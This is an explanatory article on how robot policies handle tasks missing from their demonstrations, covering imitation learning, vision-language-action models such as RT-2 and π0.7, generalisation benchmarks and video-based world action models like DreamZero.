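# Robots and tasks missing from their demonstrations: what pretrained models add, and how far skills transfer between simulation and reality

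## Imitation, pretrained models and the meaning of a new task

In robot learning, engineers fit a robot's controller to data instead of writing it by hand. The resulting controller, called a *policy*, is a function that takes what the robot observes and returns what it does next. Today it is almost always a neural network. For an arm on a bench, the observation is typically one or more camera images, the current joint angles and an instruction in words. The action is typically a small movement of the hand plus a command to open or close the gripper. Most such policies are trained by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, a computer records the images and commands, and a network learns to produce the same commands from the same images.

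People can demonstrate only a limited number of tasks, and a robot in a house or warehouse will face others. Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. One is to build the policy from a large model pretrained on web text and images, in the hope that its knowledge carries over to tasks nobody demonstrated. The other is to let the robot practise, on a physical bench or in a simulator, with an automatic score instead of a human teacher.

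### Copying demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions with a label for the task. Demonstrations are slow to collect. For one well-known dataset, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had workers steer them through more than 130,000 episodes over 17 months (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). The dataset's instructions cover seven skills, such as picking up an object, knocking one over and opening a drawer.

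The simplest way to learn from such recordings is *behavioural cloning*. The policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person actually took. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, write the loss as

L(θ) = −E [ log π_θ(a | h, g) ]

where π_θ is the policy with its adjustable weights θ, a the recorded action, h the observations up to that moment, g the task, and E an average over the demonstrations. This is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that moment is about 0.1; if it gave it 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Some policies output a single action instead of a distribution, and for those the usual loss is the squared distance between the output and the recording.

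The formula does not measure whether the robot completed the task, and a policy with a low loss can still fail often. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a two-armed robot had to fit a peg into a socket. The version of the policy with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations did not succeed at a reasonable rate. When training continued for at least ten times as long, the success rate rose substantially.

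A second difficulty is drift. If every demonstrator approached the cup from directly above and the cloned policy comes down a centimetre to the left, the camera shows a view that occurs in no demonstration. The policy has to extrapolate, so its next command is probably worse and leads to a view even less like the demonstrations. This violates ordinary supervised learning's assumption that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases, because the policy's own actions determine which cases come next.

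Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Let the policy err with probability ε on the states the expert visits, let the task last T steps, and let each step cost at most 1. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. The reasoning behind the square is short. A first mistake can happen at any of T steps, each time with probability ε, and after it every remaining step, up to T of them, may go wrong as well. With one error in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, independent errors would add up to 0.1 mistakes per attempt. The bound allows 10, and there are problems on which cloning really does that badly.

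Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts by running the learned policy. The expert then labels each state the policy reached with the correct action, these labels are added to the dataset, the policy is retrained, and the process repeats. The policy's shortfall relative to the expert then grows in proportion to the task length T, provided the expert could recover quickly from a single wrong move. The method requires an expert to be available during training.

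Later theory has revised the estimate in both directions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews earlier results for discrete choices, according to which plain cloning does no worse than the quadratic rate and a modified loss can remove the dependence on task length altogether. Robot arms, however, move continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can then grow exponentially with task length even when the system being controlled is stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that demonstrations with good coverage of the possible states avoid this. Many current policies output a *chunk* of future actions at once. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) sets out a common argument for executing long chunks, which is that fewer decisions give errors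 fewer chances to compound.

Drift matters here because an undemonstrated task poses a more severe version of the same problem. The policy may start outside the demonstrated states, instead of drifting out of them after a mistake.

### From a vision-language model to a robot policy

A *foundation model* is a large model that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to other uses. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and produces text. It can name a strawberry or read a label, but it has no output that moves a motor. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, added such an output by writing robot actions as text.

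The idea is easiest to see in a two-dimensional case. In LanguageTable, a benchmark with a physical and a simulated version, an arm pushes coloured blocks around a board, and an action is just a small shift in x and y. Ghasemipour and colleagues, who reuse RT-2's design, encode each shift in four tokens, a token being the unit of text that a language model outputs:

1. a plus or minus sign for x
2. a whole number from 0 to 10 for x
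3. a plus or minus sign for y
4. a whole number from 0 to 10 for y

A long push in the positive x direction with a small movement in the negative y direction might be written as "+ 7 − 2". The real movement is continuous, so the code rounds it to the nearest available value, which leaves 441 distinct moves.

Once actions are text, a language model's usual training objective, predicting the next token, is the cloning loss. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the four correct tokens 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the action has probability 0.216 and the loss is about 1.53. Because this treats numbers as words, putting probability on 6 when the recording has a 7 raises the loss exactly as much as putting it on 0.

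RT-2 controlled an arm in three dimensions with eight numbers per action. One indicates whether to stop, three give the hand's displacement, three its rotation, and one the gripper's position. The range of each continuous quantity is divided into 256 equal bins, and the model writes all eight numbers in a row; Lee gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" as an example. The prompt is a camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out the instruction. The robot makes a small movement and sends a new image, and the cycle repeats, one to three times a second for the largest version. Brohan and colleagues trained the model on the original web data as well as the robot data so that it would not lose what it had learned before. Researchers call this type of model a *vision-language-action model*.

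Pretraining on web data made no measurable difference on instructions that appeared in the demonstrations. The two RT-2 models succeeded in 91 and 93 per cent of trials, and RT-1, a much smaller predecessor without vision-language pretraining, succeeded in 92 per cent. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both RT-2 models averaged 62 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for RT-1. Size alone does not explain this gap, because a five-billion-parameter version trained from random weights succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials under unfamiliar conditions, while the same network starting from pretrained weights succeeded in 42 per cent. The pretraining data for one of the two RT-2 models included robot images for planning questions, which may have made some test scenes less unfamiliar, though none of that material contained low-level actions.

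The best-known demonstration used a can of Coca-Cola and framed photographs of celebrities on a counter. When told to move the can to Taylor Swift, the robot moved it to her photograph, although she appears nowhere in the robot data. The motion, carrying a can to a spot next to something, was already familiar from that data. Brohan and colleagues state that web pretraining gave the robot no ability to perform new motions. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel, and grasping an object by its handle. On the pushing board, it moved to the right object but then lost control of it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana did not move as a block would when pushed.

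Since then, the output format has changed more than the principle. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, find the field converging on chunks of continuous actions, which removes the rounding. These chunks are often produced by *flow matching*, in which a network starts from random numbers and shifts them in several small steps until they form a plausible movement. In the supervised stage, models still learn from recorded actions.

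### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning uses a different signal. Where imitation learning works from the discrepancy between the robot's behaviour and an expert's, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, puts the distinction, reinforcement learning works from a *reward*, a number that scores what happened at each step. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

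R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues use 0.9.

A robot pushes a block towards a corner of a table and gets a reward of 1 when the block arrives and 0 at every other step. If the block arrives on the third push, the return is 0.9², or 0.81. A roundabout route of six pushes has a return of only 0.59 because the reward is discounted for more steps. The *value* of a position is the expected return from there under a given policy. If the policy reaches the corner in three pushes half the time and otherwise knocks the block to the floor, the value of the starting position is about 0.41. A better policy would give the same position a higher value.

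Reinforcement learning tries actions and makes those with a high return more probable. It can therefore favor a motion that no person recorded, which can never score well under the cloning loss because that loss only measures whether an action matches what a person did. However, somebody has to supply the reward, and hand-written reward rules tend to need repeated rounds of training and patching. On a physical bench, they also need instruments that can measure what the rules refer to.

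Practice on a physical robot also takes time, wears out equipment and needs people to put things back in place, which is one reason for using a physics simulator. This program stores the position, orientation and velocity of every object in a scene, along with its shape, mass and friction. At each time step, commonly a few thousandths of a second, it takes the motor commands, finds which objects touch, computes the forces from motors, gravity and contact, and updates every position and velocity. A renderer then draws the view from the robot's cameras. Many copies can run at once, faster than real time, and resetting them takes no human effort. Simulators can also be used to collect demonstrations. For the peg task, Ghasemipour and colleagues had people wearing a virtual-reality headset steer simulated arms in the MuJoCo simulator. Because the program stores the exact state of the scene, researchers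 can also use information missing from the camera images. In the peg task, the images did not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a small bonus to the reward whenever the simulator detected that it had. The simulation is approximate, and its errors in contact, friction and appearance can change how a policy performs.

### What "absent from the data" can mean

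"New" means quite different things in different reports of robots doing new tasks. These meanings can be ordered roughly by how far the required movements depart from those recorded in the demonstrations.

| What is new | Everyday example | What differs from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Putting a mug on a shelf in a kitchen with different tiles and lighting | The image |
| Wording | "Put the cup away" instead of "place the mug on the shelf" | The words |
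| Object, with an old motion | Picking up a lemon after practice with tennis balls | The image and the words; the grip hardly at all |
| Combination of known skills | Putting a spoon in a closed drawer, after separate demonstrations of opening drawers and of moving spoons | The words and the sequence of motions |
| Motion | Unscrewing a jar lid, after demonstrations that only lift jars | The words and the motion itself |
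| Robot body | Folding a towel with longer arms and a different hand | The image and nearly every motor command |

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, give a test for the right-hand column. They start from a task the robot can already do and change one thing. The change is visual if the first camera image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be more than one of these. Their scheme counts a new object as all three, because a courgette, for example, differs slightly from a carrot in shape and weight. It leaves out changes to the order of steps in a long task.

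For robots, *semantic generalisation* means applying a motion already learned to a new object, word or scene. *Behavioural generalisation* is producing a motion or strategy that the demonstrations did not contain. The Taylor Swift test involves only semantic generalisation. Success on it is no evidence that the robot could unscrew a lid, even though the task is new in the everyday sense. The two kinds of generalisation also draw on different knowledge. Web pages contain many pictures of named celebrities but much less about how hard to press on a wet plate. Sa and colleagues note that vision-language models recognise objects but cannot predict contact forces.

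Including a language model does not guarantee semantic generalisation either. In the taxonomy paper's tests of three open models on a kitchen-sink bench, semantic generalisation was mostly weak. Using a much larger language model raised average success on reworded instructions from 18 to 35 per cent, a difference too small to be significant with so few trials. More varied robot data raised success from 22 to 48 per cent on changes that affected both the image and the motion. These models are small by current standards, and several were trained on a single robot dataset, so the percentages are dated. The results still show that the ladder is not a ranking of difficulty, since a policy can fail on a lower rung and pass on a higher one.

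The rungs can also be hard to tell apart. Pushing a banana across a table takes more than applying an old motion to a new object, even if the demonstrations show people pushing blocks. A banana pushed carelessly spins on the spot, and moving it in a straight line requires a choice of contact point that blocks never did, which is why Ghasemipour and colleagues class their own banana experiment as behavioural. Classifying a task this way requires asking what an expert's hand would do differently and whether anything like it occurs in the recordings, because the instruction alone doesn't provide that information.

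## New tasks attempted from language and image knowledge

RT-2 succeeded at new tasks by reusing motions from its demonstrations. Physical Intelligence makes a larger claim for π0.7, a vision-language-action model it released in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model recombines skills from separate tasks to do things for which the company collected no demonstrations, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The model also folded shirts on a robot for which the company had no folding data.

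### Inside π0.7

The network has about five billion parameters. Four billion of them form the backbone, which processes the camera images and text and starts from Gemma3, an open vision-language model from Google. An *action expert* of 860 million parameters takes the backbone's activations as input and uses flow matching to produce a chunk of 50 movements. On most of the company's robots, a chunk covers one second, and the robot executes the first 15 or 25 movements before switching to a newer chunk.

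Training adjusts a network by passing corrections, called gradients, back from the output through every layer that contributed to it. Ai and colleagues block the action expert's gradients at the boundary with the backbone, so the action expert can read the backbone without altering it. The backbone learns about movement separately, by predicting the same actions as compressed tokens with the ordinary next-token loss of language models, which is comparatively stable. The robot does not use these tokens when it runs.

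Earlier versions of the model received only a short description of the task. The prompt for π0.7 has up to five parts.

| Part of the prompt | Example or content | Where it comes from when the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Peel vegetables" | The user |
| Subtask | "Pick up the peeler" | A second, high-level policy, or a person |
| Subgoal images | The scene as each camera should see it shortly | An image generator |
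| Episode metadata | Length of the episode, quality from 1 to 5, whether a mistake occurs | Fixed values that request fast, clean work |
| Control mode | Joint angles or hand position | The developers' choice |

The metadata lets the developers train on bad recordings. Their dataset includes failed demonstrations and episodes in which earlier policies controlled the robot. If half the recordings of a fold are quick and neat and the other half contain a fumble, plain cloning makes both more probable. With labels, the network can associate the fumble with a low score, and at run time the developers always request quality 5, no mistakes and an episode shorter than about 85 per cent of the recorded ones. To test this, they trained eight models on laundry data, using the best 30, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the recordings, each with and without labels. Adding the worse recordings could lower performance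 in the models trained without labels, while performance kept rising in those trained with them.

The subgoal images come from a separate 14-billion-parameter model adapted from the existing image generator BAGEL. It takes the current camera views and the subtask text, and its training target is the real frame from the end of that subtask. Its training data also include videos of people, image-editing examples and other video. A picture of the near future simplifies the policy's task to finding the movement that leads from the current image to the subgoal image, which it can do without modeling the subgoal's purpose. Knowledge from the web therefore reaches the robot through both the policy's own backbone and the generator's pictures.

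Only a quarter of the policy's training examples include subgoal images, and training randomly omits other parts of the prompt, so the policy can run with whichever parts are available. Some of the subgoal images used in training are generated, which teaches the policy to tolerate the generator's flaws.

### From the microwave to the fridge

In the company's data for one kitchen task, robots take food out of a fridge and put it in a microwave. Nobody collected data in the other direction. A policy can reach a low cloning loss on such data while ignoring the instruction, because the sight of the kitchen is enough to predict what comes next. Ai and colleagues therefore asked for the reverse, moving a plate of frozen food from the microwave to the fridge. A run works roughly like this (the wording of the subtasks is illustrative):

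1. The high-level policy reads the task and outputs a subtask, such as "take the plate out of the microwave".
2. The image generator draws the same kitchen from the same viewpoints, with the plate out of the microwave.
3. The policy takes in the real views, the drawn views and the text, and outputs a chunk of movements.
4. When the subtask changes, or after four seconds, the generator draws a new set. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.
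5. With the subtask "put the plate in the fridge", the drawn images show the plate on a fridge shelf, where the recorded task never put it.

The robot can earn six points: one for opening each of the two doors, one for closing each door, one for removing the plate and one for putting it in the fridge. The developers found the subgoal images critical for success on this task. Opening doors and moving plates were familiar motions, so the images probably helped by showing the direction of the task in a form that made it harder for the robot to fall back on the habit it had learned from the data.

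### Results without demonstrations

For some short tasks, a plain instruction was enough. The robot pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones and a ruler with a cloth, and spun a desk fan. Subgoal images made little difference on these tasks, which fits the explanation above, since the robot had no opposite habit to overcome.

In Physical Intelligence's post announcing its model *π0.7* (2026), a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed part of the task, but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the job with commands such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The same coaching worked for emptying the air fryer and for toasting a bagel. The company's earlier models did very poorly under coaching because they could not follow the individual commands.

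The developers then trained the high-level policy on the coaching sessions, and it learned to issue the commands itself. On five tasks, the resulting autonomous system performed about as well as the coached one, although nobody had steered the robot through any of them by remote control. The system learned the order of the steps from coaching, but the robot already had to be able to do each step when told. Coaching could not teach a robot to unscrew a lid, for example, if nothing in its data resembled unscrewing. The autonomous runs were also no longer fully zero-shot, because a person had supplied the plan.

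Shirt folding instead tested whether π0.7 could transfer a skill to a different robot. The company had collected its folding data mostly on a small two-armed robot and none on the UR5e, a pair of longer, heavier industrial arms. For comparison, it recruited ten operators with an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience. They had never folded a shirt with the UR5e, and each made three attempts without practising. They succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts and earned 90.9 per cent of the available points. π0.7, with subgoal images, succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts and earned 85.6 per cent of the points.

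These figures support calling the two success rates "comparable", but not a finer distinction. Twenty-four successes in 30 trials are consistent with an underlying rate from about 63 to 90 per cent. No whole number of successes in 30 trials gives 80.6 per cent, so the exact count behind the human figure is unclear. The operators were controlling an awkward machine remotely, so their results are weak evidence of how well people fold shirts.

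The robot's technique is more informative than the score. Operators often tilted the small robot's gripper to pin the cloth against the table. π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above on the UR5e, which suits those arms better. This is behavioural generalisation as defined earlier, at least relative to the folding data. But the training set also included the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, and π0.7 may have learned the vertical grip from those.

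Overall, Ai and colleagues put success on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot at 60 to 80 per cent. Success on tasks in the training data often exceeds 90 per cent.

### Were the tasks really unseen?

Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot establish which tasks were unseen. They use "unseen" to mean that they did not deliberately collect data for the task. Their dataset is so large that a related skill may appear in it under another label or incidentally as part of another task. After a long search for the source of the air fryer behaviour, Physical Intelligence found two episodes from a home in which a robot handled an air fryer's basket, along with relevant material in DROID, an open dataset recorded on a different arm. Similar appliances also appeared in the videos of people. None of this looked much like the test, but the robot's training data had included air fryers.

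They reply that compositional generalisation means recombining familiar parts. For someone who wants a robot to load an air fryer, it matters little whether the behaviour is new or a new arrangement of old parts, because nobody has to collect demonstrations in either case. This is a sound practical argument, but it is less help in predicting whether the robot will succeed at the next task, because that depends on whether the right parts are in a private dataset that even its owners find hard to search.

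The developers trained one version of π0.7 without the 20 per cent of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20 per cent. Both had the same amount of data, but the version without the varied portion did substantially worse on unseen short tasks. Ai and colleagues conclude that variety improves generalisation. Another possible explanation is that the varied portion contained the tasks most similar to the test tasks. Testing this would require removing those tasks while keeping the rest of the variety, and they are hard to find.

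### Twelve models in a controlled simulation

A benchmark with a public training set makes novelty easier to define. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, as its reference and adds 270 new scenes in six groups, each aimed at one ability. Some scenes rearrange what LIBERO already covers, while others introduce objects, layouts, instructions or task structures that it lacks. Twelve models attempted every scene 50 times without further training.

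| Ability | Within LIBERO's range, mean of 12 models | Outside it, mean of 12 models | Outside it, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 45.0% | 8.3% | 49.1% |
| Understanding the instruction | 33.2% | 7.2% | 42.7% |
| Common sense and world knowledge | 40.5% | 7.9% | 46.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 16.0% | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Choosing and ordering actions | 34.7% | 8.4% | 65.6% |
| Combining skills | 28.1% | 2.8% | 22.0% |

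The mean score over all scenes was 22.3 per cent. One model with a reported 99.1 per cent on LIBERO itself scored 8.0 per cent. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note a similar drop after a much smaller change. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, exceeds 95 per cent on standard LIBERO but drops to about a quarter when the objects start in different positions.

Outside LIBERO's range, the models were weakest at combining skills, and nine of the twelve scored zero on it. Physical Intelligence reports this ability for π0.7, which was not among the twelve. Model size did not predict the ranking. π0.5, with three billion parameters, came first at 57.0 per cent, ahead of all five models with seven to nine billion. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its more varied training data may be one reason. If so, it is again unclear what counts as unseen, because a scene can be new relative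 to LIBERO and still resemble something in π0.5's earlier training.

The scores are probably somewhat harsh, because even a completed task counts as a failure if it takes more than 1.1 times the average number of steps a person needed. π0.5 could also learn, from demonstrations of similar tasks, to handle scenes that pretraining had not prepared it for. Xiao and colleagues took some of the scenes that every model had failed, added variations, and fine-tuned π0.5 on about 5,200 successful demonstrations of them. Its score on held-out scenes of the same kind rose by 72.4 points, though there were only six such scenes.

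### A vision-language model with no robot training

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) skip the robot data altogether in *VLMs are Native Action Models*. They argue that a general vision-language model already knows much of what simple manipulation requires, but lacks an explanation of the robot's controls. A policy trained on demonstrations has to work out from examples whether a positive number means left or right, whether that is relative to the table or the hand, and how far one unit is. Yi and colleagues give the model this information directly.

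The system draws three coloured arrows onto the image from the camera on the robot's wrist. The red arrow runs across the gap between the gripper's fingers, the blue arrow points forward along them, and the green arrow is perpendicular to both. A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface along the blue arrow. The prompt describes the arrows and the output format, and the model outputs one line of text containing a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation and a gripper opening. In the paper's example, the direction is (0.40, −0.10, 0.91) and the distance is 6 cm. Multiplying them gives a movement of 2.4 cm along red, 0.6 cm backwards along green and about 5.5 cm along blue. Standard geometry converts this into joint angles, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats with new images.

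This approach succeeded in 79.4 per cent of trials with Qwen-3.8-27B, an open model of 27 billion parameters, over six tasks with 30 trials each. It closed a laptop every time and picked up a cucumber in 93.3 per cent of trials, but folded a towel in only a third. Yi and colleagues compared it with four vision-language-action models, each fine-tuned on demonstrations of the same tasks. With 30 demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded in 76.1 per cent of trials and the other three in between 56.7 and 67.8 per cent. Yi and colleagues conclude in their summary that 30 demonstrations were enough to match the untrained Qwen model, which is right for π0.5, but the other three needed about 40. With 50 demonstrations per task, all four did better than Qwen.

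The ranking reversed when the objects and their positions changed. The untrained model, which had not learned positions from demonstrations, stayed at 77.3 per cent, while the best fine-tuned policy, with 50 demonstrations per task, fell to 40.2 per cent.

The method generally failed a harder set of tasks, which included hanging a cup on a peg, putting a ring on a peg, opening a laptop and folding a T-shirt. General knowledge of images and language was enough for reaching, gripping and pushing, but not for tasks that needed precision or a long sequence of actions. Removing either the drawn arrows or the depth measurement reduced success to zero on every task. Without step-by-step reasoning before each action, average success was 11.7 per cent. Larger models did better up to 27 billion parameters, but a version with 397 billion added little. The leading proprietary models did better still.

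Lai and colleagues got less favourable results in a much larger study of over 470,000 simulated attempts. When they asked vision-language models to output gripper positions in three dimensions, most attempts failed, even with Claude Opus 5.5 at high reasoning effort. The models did far better when they gave a vision-language-action model short commands in words, especially if they also marked the target on the image. The two findings may be compatible, since Yi and colleagues also had no success with their model once they removed the arrows or the depth reading. Both suggest that these models often identify the right action but have trouble expressing it as coordinates.

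A robot that consults a large model at every step spends much of its time waiting. Lai and colleagues instead had the large model write a control program in advance, refine it on training episodes and then leave the robot to run it. This division of labour, which they recommend, was faster on one benchmark, where episodes took 31 to 35 seconds, compared with 43 to 327 seconds for designs that called the model during the episode. The program could call a vision-language-action model for familiar motions, but when objects had moved, the strongest model did better with code that located them by depth and sent the gripper there directly.

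### What robot training does to pretrained knowledge

A model with no robot training coped better with moved objects than models with plenty of it, so fine-tuning on robot data may destroy some of the knowledge it is supposed to exploit. Fine-tuned models do much worse at answering questions about pictures. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 starts, scored 53.8 on a standard set of such questions. π0.5 scored 8.2, even though its training had included language tasks alongside the robot data. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that another model's score on the POPE test fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent after training only on robot data. Mixing in equal amounts of question-answering data did not prevent the degradation.

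These numbers overstate the damage to the robot's usable knowledge. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero means the model no longer produces usable answers, though it might still recognise the objects. π0.5, for example, scored 8.2 on picture questions but had the best score of the twelve models in VLA-GAUGE on common sense and world knowledge, 61.8 per cent (the two studies may have used different versions of the model).

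Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, designed a test that measures the knowledge through action. A robot has to put a cube on one of three cards, each showing an emoji, according to a description in words. Emojis are common on the web and almost absent from robot data. The study separates two abilities with a simple product:

overall success = execution × recognition

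Execution is the share of trials in which the robot puts the cube on any card, and recognition is the share of those trials in which it chooses the right card. If a robot put the cube on a card in 90 of 100 trials, and on the right card in 36, its recognition would be 40 per cent, barely better than picking at random from three cards.

The original vision-language model could identify about nine in ten of the emojis. After standard robot training, the policy handled the cube well but often chose the wrong card when the emoji had not appeared in fine-tuning. Skipping the large robot dataset and fine-tuning the vision-language model directly kept recognition above 90 per cent, but the robot took much longer to learn even this simple movement. Mixing questions about pictures into the robot training improved the result, as did having the network predict compact codes for motion as well as the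 robot's commands. Training on actions rounded into bins made both execution and recognition worse. This last finding seems to conflict with π0.7, whose backbone learns from action tokens, but π0.7 encodes actions differently and blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. The ablations of π0.7 vary its data and prompt but leave the block in place, so they do not measure how much it contributes.

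Part of the lost ability can be put back afterwards. Aissi and colleagues subtract the original model's weights from the robot model's and split the difference in each layer into independent components, ranked by size. They then add the components back to the original weights in adjustable amounts:

merged weights = original weights + α₁ × component 1 + α₂ × component 2 + …

Setting every α to 0 gives the original vision-language model, and setting every α to 1 gives the robot policy. A short optimisation finds values in between that preserve both abilities. For π0.5, the merged model scored 48.7 on picture questions and succeeded in 88 to 93 per cent of trials on three groups of LIBERO tasks, close to the unmerged policy's results. A plain average of the two sets of weights, tried with a related robot model, never completed a task. The policy could already do the LIBERO tasks, so these results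 don't show whether the recovered knowledge would help on an unfamiliar one. One reason for caution is that *VLM4VLA* (2026), which compares many vision-language models as starting points for robot policies, finds a clear gap between what vision-language models and robot policies need, particularly in how they encode images.

*Actions as Language* (2025) instead limits the damage during training. It rewrites robot actions as text resembling the model's pretraining data and trains only a small set of added weights. The resulting policy kept over 85 per cent of the original model's performance on questions about pictures. In a set of more than 800 trials on a physical robot, it also carried out tasks with objects and instructions missing from its training data.

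## New tasks attempted from video prediction or a single demonstration

The policies described so far draw on models trained on text and still images. Text and images are a poor source of unfamiliar motions, because a caption such as "a woman ties her shoe" doesn't describe how her fingers move. Researchers have therefore turned to ordinary video, which is plentiful on the web, and to recordings of physical work paired with data on hand movements, which someone has to collect.

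### Predicting the video and the movement together

A *world action model* is a policy built on a video-generation model that predicts future frames and actions together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter example that NVIDIA released in February 2026. They argue that a vision-language model can specify what a robot should do but has no good representation of how to do it. In their example, a vision-language-action model (VLA) would fail to untie a shoelace if nobody had demonstrated it. A video of someone untying a shoelace shows the motion frame by frame. Yilun Du, whose Harvard team built a related system, makes the same argument in John's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (2026): "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves."

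DreamZero starts from Wan2.1, an open model that turns a still image and a text prompt into a short clip. From the recent camera frames, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, it generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and, for a two-armed robot, the 48 motor commands that go with it. Ye and colleagues write the probability of this joint output as a product:

p(future frames, actions | past frames, instruction, joints) = p(future frames | past frames, instruction, joints) × p(actions | past and future frames, joints)

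The first factor is video prediction. The second is *inverse dynamics*, which means working out the commands that lead from the present view to the predicted one. The instruction appears only in the video factor. To untie a shoelace, the model must predict that pulling the two loops apart undoes the bow, which is a common sight in web video. It needs robot data only to learn which commands move the grippers to their predicted positions, and it can learn that from recordings of quite different jobs. π0.7 also receives generated pictures of the near future, but they are stills from a separate generator, whereas DreamZero produces pictures and commands in one network.

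Both outputs come from flow matching. During training, the program mixes each clean chunk of video and actions, x₁, with random noise, x₀:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network receives x_t and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from noise to data. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted direction and the true one. Suppose a recorded command is 0.6 on a normalised scale, the noise is −0.2 and t is 0.5. The network receives 0.2 and should output 0.8. Following that direction from t = 0.5 to t = 1 gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise and takes several such steps, which gradually remove the noise from the picture and the commands together.

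Generated video usually degrades as it gets longer, because each new frame builds on errors in the previous ones. DreamZero stops these errors from accumulating by replacing its predicted frames with real ones from the robot's camera after each chunk. The robot can still drift into scenes that no demonstration covers, which is an older problem with imitation learning.

### Making it fast enough

On a single GPU, a plain implementation takes about 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would spend most of its time waiting. Ye and colleagues let the arm execute its current chunk of movement while the network computes the next. The network still has to finish well before the current chunk ends, and they aimed for a computation time of less than about 200 milliseconds.

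Several changes shorten the computation. The generator normally runs twice per step, once with the instruction and once without, to strengthen the instruction's effect. These two runs can happen at the same time on separate GPUs. When successive steps point in nearly the same direction, the program reuses the earlier result, which reduces the number of full passes through the network from 16 to about four. Better compiled code and lower-precision arithmetic bring the computation time down to roughly 350 milliseconds.

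Going from four steps to one is harder because the commands have to be final while the video is still mostly noise. A variant called DreamZero-Flash is trained for this with heavily noised video and actions at every noise level. On a table-clearing task, the standard model achieved 83 per cent of the possible progress with four steps and 52 per cent with one, while Flash achieved 74 per cent with one. At 150 milliseconds per chunk, the system makes about seven predictions a second on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips, whereas current VLAs can exceed 20 a second on consumer graphics cards.

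### Unseen tasks

For the main tests, operators recorded about 500 hours of work with the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, in 22 places including homes, supermarkets and offices. They retired each task after 50 episodes and had to think of new ones. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on these recordings and compared the results. They tested two versions of each VLA, one that started from vision-language weights alone and one that started from official weights already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. They also trained a separate DreamZero on the open DROID dataset, which was recorded with a single Franka arm. The table compares DreamZero with the VLAs that had earlier robot training; the Franka rows give the better of the two VLAs on each measure.

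| Test | Measure | DreamZero | VLA with earlier robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 10 familiar tasks | Progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, 10 unseen tasks | Progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, 20 unseen tasks | Progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, 20 unseen tasks | Tasks completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

DreamZero made 2.4 times as much progress as the pretrained VLAs on AgiBot's unseen tasks, and about 1.5 times as much on the Franka arm. Progress includes credit for partly finished tasks, and the pretrained VLAs earned some of theirs by reaching for an object and trying to grasp it regardless of the instruction. Completion is a stricter measure. With two attempts per task, DreamZero completed nine of 40 attempts (22.5 per cent), compared with five for GR00T N1.6 and three for π0.5. These are too few completions to rank the models with confidence.

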